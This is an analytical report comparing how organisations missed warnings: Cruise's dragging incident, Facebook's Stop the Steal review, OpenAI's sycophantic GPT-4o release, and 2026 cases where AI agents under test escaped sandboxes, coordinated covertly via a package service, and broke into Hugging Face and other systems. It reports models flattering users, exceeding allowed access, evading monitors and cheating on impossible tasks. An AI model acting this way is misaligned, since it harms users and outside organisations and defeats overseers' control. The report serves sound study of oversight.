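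By the time Cruise staff learned about the dragging, they already had an account of the accident that focused on the Nissan. This resembles threat rigidity, the narrowing of attention that Staw and colleagues described.

Cruise's senior leaders deliberately left the press statement uncorrected because they thought they would lose credibility by changing it. Communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the taxi had stopped immediately, although senior members of the team knew it had moved. Cruise was trying to expand and wanted to avoid more bad headlines, so commercial incentives explain this conduct better than routine does.

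The written reports to NHTSA are harder to explain as concealment, because Cruise had sent the agency the full video 57 minutes before it filed the first report. A paralegal drafted that report without knowing about the dragging. Those who had to approve it included the deputy general counsel, who had called the car's movement the biggest issue that morning. Some staff believed the form covered only the collision, although its instructions asked for "post-crash details".

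A second report was due within ten days of the accident. The paralegal asked colleagues in a single message whether there was any news about the incident and how the pedestrian was. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database and reported that there were no updates. Cruise required a second person to review the report only if the paralegal decided that something needed changing, so the procedure could not catch an omission. The dragging appeared in the third report, after GM had urged a fuller review.

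Cruise also had a playbook for its most serious class of incident. At least one employee said staff had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Leaders closed the emergency meeting the next evening. Employees suggested forming a smaller group to follow the case, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set one up.

The response step failed for a different reason. Safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should take its taxis off the road until it could fix the fault. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Before the accident, the company's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record showed such collisions were rare, but it contained almost no evidence about what a car would do after one. Vogt had the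 information and the authority to act, so a better procedure for passing warnings upward would not have helped. He may have honestly misjudged the risk, but he also had a commercial reason to keep the taxis running.

IoT World Today reported that Cruise later acknowledged it had "failed to live up to the justifiable expectations" of regulators and communities. But one government affairs director told Quinn Emanuel that he stood by the federal briefing, because NHTSA could have asked questions. Cruise employees also said that they had shown the full video to the city's police, fire and transport officials on 3 October and discussed the dragging with them. If so, the company was not trying to hide the dragging from every official.

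### Facebook and the harm between the groups

The first Facebook group called Stop the Steal appeared on election night, 3 November 2020, and spread the false claim that Donald Trump had won. Employees were watching with concern within hours of the polls closing, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). Facebook soon disabled the group because its comments contained so much hate and incitement to violence, but others quickly replaced it. On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol.

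An internal task force at Facebook then reviewed how the company had handled the movement. BuzzFeed News revealed this in April 2021 in *Hindsight Is 20/20* and published the review's full text a few days later.

Facebook removed a group or page only when its violations passed a threshold, and most individual posts and comments didn't break any rules. The task force concluded that staff had missed the movement because they looked at each group on its own. NASA's engineers had likewise examined each case of O-ring damage separately.

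Such a rule can miss many harmful posts, as an invented example shows. Suppose Facebook removes any group in which at least 5 per cent of posts incite violence, and the usual rate in political groups is 1 per cent. Forty groups with a rate of 4 per cent and 1,000 posts a day each would all stay up, and together they would produce 1,600 posts inciting violence a day. Forty ordinary political groups of the same size would produce 400.

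The review found that the real groups had a lot of organisation behind them. Two-thirds of members joined through an invitation, and 0.3 per cent of inviters sent 30 per cent of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited about 500 or more others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. Facebook had limited each person to 100 invitations a day after seeing anti-quarantine groups grow in a similar way, but 137 people could still send 13,700 a day between them.

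Facebook's rules on coordinated campaigns mainly covered fake accounts, but most of the movement's organisers were real people. The task force wrote that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". Facebook also classed Stop the Steal differently from Storm the Capitol, a related wave of events, so staff could not count violations under the two names together.

The company had prepared emergency measures for the election, called "Break the Glass". These included temporary limits on what a group or its most active members could do, so staff could slow a group down without deleting it. But the review describes satisfaction at getting through election night without a major incident, just as the movement was beginning to grow. Facebook later used such measures against an offshoot, the Patriot Party. When it disabled a group, it restricted the groups that many of the members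 joined next.

The task force credits what staff had learned from Stop the Steal with keeping the Patriot Party small, but its own account suggests other reasons. The offshoot had fewer famous supporters, and only 1.1 per cent of members of the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook acted against joined one of the Patriot Party groups it acted against.

Facebook measured the problem fairly well in this case. Staff could see high rates of hate and incitement from the earliest groups onward, and nearly all of Facebook's fastest-growing groups belonged to the movement at its peak. But the company had no category for a harmful movement of real people, so staff struggled to interpret what they saw. The company mainly responded by removing groups one at a time.

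Media Matters, an American media watchdog, doubted that staff had been unsure whether anyone was coordinating the movement, since they had data on shared membership and prolific inviters. The objection is fair, although some of the analysis came later, with methods that the task force was still developing. Media Matters also argued that Facebook kept its rules vague on purpose to avoid accountability. The company did have reasons to avoid confronting a large political movement that included many of its users. Free expression was also a real concern, because many members may just have been frightened and confused. The review does not record what executives discussed, so we cannot tell from it how much any of this mattered to them.

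Facebook's public response was mostly about the document itself. A spokesperson said its authors had shared it with the whole company by mistake and had then restricted access themselves. One employee suspected the company often removed critical writing once it attracted attention. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told a congressional committee the month before that the company had not caught everything, but had "made our services inhospitable to those who might do harm". Neither company statement addresses the finding that the rules were built around single groups and posts.

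### How far to trust each inquiry

The NTSB has a legal duty to investigate accidents and does not assign blame. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses somewhat less reason to hide mistakes. Its investigators could also check what people told them. The operator said she had been using the test car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data and her phone records contradicted her. Investigators also compared much of Uber's data with recordings from Volvo's equipment.

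The NTSB report is less informative about why Uber made its choices, because it mostly gives the company's stated reasons and not the messages in which managers discussed them. It attributes Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture", but much of its evidence is about missing procedures and procedures that staff did not follow. This evidence supports the explanation based on routines more directly than the word "culture" suggests.

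Quinn Emanuel had the messages, so it could often establish who knew what and when, to the minute. But it interviewed no regulators, some former employees declined to talk or did not reply, and it could not determine for certain which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Cruise paid for the report, and GM hoped its admissions would help get the cars back on the road, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*.

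The law firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and said that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. This conclusion suited the company, which had since replaced its senior managers and was facing a US Justice Department investigation (Liedtke, 2024). Yet the report also includes many embarrassing messages. It is more reliable on who knew about the dragging than on what they intended.

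The Facebook review is almost certainly genuine. A company spokesperson discussed it publicly, and CNN obtained a copy from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed to regulators and Congress. The employees who wrote it were addressing colleagues, so they had less reason to protect the company's reputation. But they were also developing tools to analyse networks and ended by inviting colleagues to use them, which may have made a shortage of such tools seem more important. Nobody outside Facebook appears to have checked their figures. People who leak documents tend to choose damaging ones, so the review may not be typical of how Facebook examined its own work.

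The causes each inquiry found depend partly on the records it used. The NTSB examined procedures and found that many were missing, the lawyers read messages and found bad judgement, and the network analysts found a network that others had overlooked. The Cruise report is the most useful for separating the effects of routine from those of incentives, because it covers both the messages and the reporting procedure. It describes leaders who chose not to correct the press statement, and a paralegal who left the same fact out of a federal report because he misread a reply.

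## The GPT-4o sycophancy release of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own posts and from journalists who interviewed its staff, because there has been no inquiry like the NTSB's.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage over the weekend. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

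Users had noticed sooner. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Exchanges like this were funny, but OpenAI wrote that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

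### How the update taught the model to flatter

In the later stages of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving newer data and the chatbot's memory of its users.

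Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while user feedback scores the candid answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If w is the weight given to feedback, the total scores are:

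Candid: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.6 − 0.1w

Flattering: 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.4 + 0.5w

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. Suppose w starts at 0.20 and each of three changes raises it by 0.05. If an engineer tests any one change alone, w is 0.25 and the model still learns to be candid. With all three changes, w is 0.35 and the model learns to flatter.

### What the release review measured

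OpenAI's review was fairly extensive. It had several kinds of check, and the update did well on those that produced numbers.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
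| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some said it felt slightly off |

The review had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, already said that the assistant should not flatter users or "agree with them all the time", as quoted by Fortune. Staff could therefore approve a model that broke a published rule without any score falling. In Cyert and March's terms, no result had fallen below its target, so nothing prompted a search.

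The spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", were meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss. They were part of the review, but OpenAI seems not to have agreed on what would happen if testers were uneasy. The testers were in much the same position as the *Challenger* engineer who could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". The safety evaluations, however, could block a launch. OpenAI later acknowledged that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked.

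OpenAI wrote that, despite good test results, it had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". It did not say who made the decision. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

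But the good scores did not really contradict the testers, because people may enjoy using a flattering model. Suppose one update in ten is too sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Their unease then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10 to 31 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60 per cent of the others. If the testers' unease and the A/B results are otherwise independent, a good A/B result should raise the probability again, to 40 per cent, yet OpenAI treated such a result as a reason to go ahead.

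There is still some reason to be cautious about expert impressions. On the same invented figures, about 69 per cent of updates that made testers uneasy would be fine, so a company that stopped a launch every time testers voiced unease would delay many sound updates. It would be more reasonable to ask the testers what bothered them and write a quick test for it.

### Why more test users would not have helped

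A larger A/B test would have made the result more precise without making it more informative about sycophancy. Suppose users compare answers from the old version and a new one. Starting from an even split, the new version's slightly worse advice lowers the share of users who prefer it by 2 percentage points, but its flattery raises that share by 5, so 53 per cent prefer it. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about one point. With a million, it is about a tenth of a point. The larger test makes the company more confident that users prefer the new version, but doesn't show that flattery is the reason.

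Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which people sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones. User preferences can also fail to reflect an improvement in safety. In May 2026 OpenAI described a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but in everyday chats users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without it.

A larger test would have included more of the rare people the model might seriously harm. But someone would have had to look for them, since people who believe ChatGPT understands them better than anyone else will probably press thumbs up. A longer test might have caught users growing tired of the flattery. It might equally have made the update look better, because people who come to depend on a chatbot use it every day.

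An average can easily hide a minority with strong feelings, which could explain how the A/B testers liked an update that the public mocked within hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in a thousand disliked the update enough to complain, there would be 500,000 complaints. Many people also posted the absurd answers they had received, so anyone at OpenAI could see what was wrong, which they could not have learned from a count of thumbs-down ratings.

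### The account from inside the company

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post says A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, but does not report that HH increased the number of people who returned.

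The two accounts also differ over what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the team never put the word "sycophancy" into its formal feedback, but they imply different failures. On OpenAI's account, the testers sensed a problem but had no category for it, so the warning was lost early. On the newspaper's account, they had named the problem correctly but still could not stop the launch, which suggests they lacked authority.

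OpenAI could probably have detected the fault before the release. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and people at OpenAI were already working on one, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Technical difficulty better explains why the rarer and more serious harm, in which people lost touch with reality over weeks of conversation, went undetected.

OpenAI had some warning. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

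In the same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a month-long study of how 981 people used ChatGPT. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea was dropped and revived only months later, after reports of severe cases had appeared.

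The rollback of HH dealt with only part of the problem. OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a March version that Altman had also described as too sycophantic, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

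### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

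The new rule gives testers' unease a weight in launch decisions that it lacked in April. Someone must still judge how much unease is enough to stop a launch. A count of the launches the rule has stopped would be better evidence that it works than OpenAI's promise.

Tests for sycophancy followed fairly quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). These scores came from fixed conversations that might draw out a flattering answer. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in answers to users and found it had fallen by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. An A/B test can therefore detect flattery if someone classifies the answers as well as counting which ones users like.

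Many users disliked GPT-5, which they found cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

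### Counting people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious trouble in their conversations. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Times investigation.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
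|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when a condition is rare. Suppose that 500 people in a million are psychotic or manic. A detector that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else will flag 700 people, or 0.07 per cent. If it wrongly flags 0.06 per cent, it will flag 1,000 people in the same population.

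The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some of these people would have been in distress anyway. OpenAI produced the estimates after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they do not measure how many people were in distress in April.

OpenAI reported large improvements in how its model responded to such people. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 97 per cent of the time by automated scoring, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. But across the three areas in the table, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers, so it is often unclear what a correct answer would be.

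By 2026, OpenAI's published tests were concentrating on mental health. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes tests in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad answers over a changing conversation. These tests are closer to how the worst cases developed than tests with fixed messages are. The card's safety chapter has no separate section on sycophancy.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users because most people use that setting. It also published its first tests designed for users under 18. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures of mental health and emotional reliance track only whether the model broke a policy. If he is right, a model could pass while agreeing with users far too readily, as long as no single answer broke a policy.

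### Did growth targets decide the matter?

The obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI launched HH because it wanted more people to use ChatGPT. There is good evidence that growth mattered. According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Internal dashboards tracked the model's effect on the number of daily users, and one person who had worked on it described the increase as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on this feedback although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

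Some of the most quoted evidence comes from after the launch. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals". These messages suggest that OpenAI kept using user feedback after the April failure, but they cannot have influenced the April decision. OpenAI told the Journal that it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

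The launch of HH fits both explanations, because HH scored well on a review that counted user approval as quality and also looked likely to bring growth. The missing sycophancy test fits both too, since it could have been an oversight or a choice. The quick rollback does not show which is right, because a company that cared only about growth would also withdraw a product that people were ridiculing.

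GPT-5 is somewhat harder to explain by the pursuit of growth alone, because OpenAI made it less agreeable at some risk to its popularity. But by then the company also had bad publicity to worry about, and it restored GPT-4o for paying customers when they complained.

The two explanations are also connected. Turley told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among staff. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson described it as a sign that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". A reviewer could therefore have favoured HH without thinking about revenue, because an earlier commercial choice had become part of how the company judged quality.

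Messages from the days before the launch would help to separate the explanations, especially if they showed whether the people who decided knew about the Slack channel and what they thought flattery would do to users. Other releases would also help, because HH increased both approval and return visits and so can't show which mattered more. A version that users preferred but returned to less often would be better evidence, as would one that failed the new sycophancy test but attracted more users. If OpenAI launched the second anyway, the lack of a sycophancy test for HH would look much less important than the growth target.

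## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

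OpenAI and its staff disagree about whether anyone had named GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release. The record of the Hugging Face breach is clearer because OpenAI has published the dates when its staff saw signs of trouble, the earliest about six weeks before the breach.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the first of these warnings came in late May. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory this way, and also noticed internet access that the experiment did not allow. OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did next.

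This was probably the best moment to act, because OpenAI was training new research models in May and June, including the one that later led the attack. It found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through unofficial channels. If OpenAI had responded quickly, it might have changed the model as well as the test.

On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but staff may have thought the alert was explained once they traced it to a hacking test, where hacking is expected.

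Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before and kept it for more than a week. Late on 4 July they overloaded the service, and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. They also rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board.

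Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC), about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data began.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet on-call staff had connected the message board with ExploitGym eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This closely fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the information.

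The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Companies routinely ask this when a supplier is hacked, but the routine gives nobody a reason to wonder whether their own company was the attacker. The connection is also much easier to see in hindsight, because outside criminals can use AI agents too.

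OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, this time about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

| Date | Who had the warning | How they treated it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | No response reported |
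| 27 June | On-call responders | Activity from a known evaluation | Let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | A security incident in a software service | Rebuilt the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff dealing with Hugging Face as a supplier | Another company's security incident | Asked about OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security responders | Unexpected model behaviour in an evaluation | Stopped the evaluation and found the link the next day |

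### Did the behaviour fall outside OpenAI's categories?

OpenAI says that agents can behave in new ways that do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It adds that recognising such behaviour may take specialists in alignment (making models act as intended), safety, security and later-stage training.

This is only partly convincing. Unauthorised internet access and an unauthorised administrator account are ordinary security problems, and staff opened a security incident on 5 July. They then responded much as they might to any flaw in a supplier's product, by closing the hole and telling the maker. That was sensible, but it did little about agents that would keep looking for others. A security engineer could reasonably treat the message board as a side effect of the compromise, but an alignment researcher would probably have found it the most alarming part.

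The impossible tasks in ExploitGym were also a hazard, but people had classed them as a scoring problem. METR notes that the benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets could not be exploited in the intended way. Besides distorting the scores, such tasks gave agents a reason to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

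The rival explanations are harder to assess. Stopping an evaluation delays research, and when OpenAI (2026) first announced the breach on 21 July, it said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". But in its account of 27 June, OpenAI did not say whether anyone was worried about delay. It wrote only that the on-call staff "advised" on the run, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped it on their own authority. If they could not, internal power may also have mattered.

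Technical difficulty helps explain the escape, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. It is a weaker explanation for the missed warnings, since staff had seen the effects of the agents' behaviour three times before the breach.

### Where OpenAI had pointed its monitors

OpenAI has automatic monitors that check an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of cheating or sabotage. According to OpenAI's technical report, this monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research workloads, and the accompanying post adds that OpenAI also monitored many of its most important training runs. The monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the breach.

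The filters that block dangerous requests would have hidden what the models could do, so OpenAI had a good reason to remove them. That reason does not apply to monitors that only read the logs, because they need not affect a model's score. OpenAI may have trusted the closed environment to contain the agents, or may have wanted to save computing power. Monitoring uses a lot of it, as OpenAI's later estimate of 20 per cent for Astra suggests.

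OpenAI replayed the events and says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. However, it had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the replay was not an independent test. METR did not assess the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of its inquiry.

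Even if the claim is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June the alert worked and staff traced it to a source inside the company, but the evaluation continued. The replay does not show what the recipient of the message would have decided.

Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can also fail when that reasoning is misleading. Anthropic ran a similar test after its Claude models had broken into outside systems, and found that one kind of monitor would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that there was no real harm. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

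### The 30-minute rule and the burden of proof

OpenAI's new rule covers its most severe alerts, such as those for a model crossing a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

Under the June arrangement, the evaluation continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule reverses this, so uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas on the eve of the *Challenger* launch it counted in favour of flying.

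The change makes sense when a pause costs far less than the harm it might prevent. If p is the probability that an alert is real, L the loss a pause would avert and C the cost of pausing, then pausing is worthwhile when:

pL > C

Suppose a pause wastes $20,000 of research time and a breach would cost $2 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. After half an hour, staff might put that chance at 10 per cent, which makes the expected loss $200,000, ten times the cost of a pause. If they stop only when danger seems more likely than not, they will still let the run continue.

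The rule might have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. A pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff first had to work out which evaluation was responsible, and the report does not give the time when they identified it. OpenAI has since worked on tools for stopping runs quickly, including its Control Room.

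The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because its application depends on what the responder counts as a false positive. The security tool had correctly detected scanning, and staff had correctly traced it to a hacking test. A responder would have to pause the run if they took "false positive" to mean that nothing happened, but could let it continue if they took it to mean that nothing unexpected happened.

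OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers could settle much of this. It would name particular behaviours, such as unauthorised coordination between agents or attempts to get round a boundary, and set a response for each level of severity. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part, who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it. The last of these matters because those in charge approved the 7 July restart without knowing what colleagues had seen.

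False alarms could weaken the rule in practice. METR reports that the July experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor watched 20,000 of them and wrongly flagged one in 200, staff would have 100 false alarms to check. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours, and staff would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI could publish how often its staff pause a run and how often they declare an alert false, since a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run should lead to some pauses that later prove unnecessary.

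### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began checking 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dated the earliest incident to April.

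While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These transcripts contained an earlier incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar severity.

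All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic named the partner in the first three as Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed, and each may have assumed that the other had checked, a problem that Widder and Nafus found among developers who build on one another's software.

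Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can find common faults but often misses rare ones. The first three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had only a 6 per cent chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99⁶), and a sample of 10 per cent a 47 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the company would have had to review about 39 per cent of all runs.

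This case supports the explanation based on routines fairly well. The evidence was in Anthropic's own files, and staff found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look, so technical difficulty cannot explain much of the delay. A simple unwillingness to spend money on safety does not explain it well either, because in April Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new features. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

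Incentives may still have played a part. A company gains little commercially from searching old test records for its own offences, and Anthropic did so only after a rival's failure had become public. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, made this point in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also said Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether the three incidents were the only ones.

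In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. After more tests, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

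The classification affects who has to act. An operational failure is mainly for the people who configure test environments to fix, while an alignment failure also requires changes from the people who train the model. Anthropic had already planned more training on one of the behaviours in July, so the trainers had some work to do under the first label, but the revised label puts much more emphasis on their work.

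By the end of August, Anthropic had added a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, and to confirm that every task can be solved. It asked them to give the model instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that the internet is unavailable. The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured and the model has been given internet access by mistake, when a statement that the internet is unavailable would be false.

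### Other developers and shared testers

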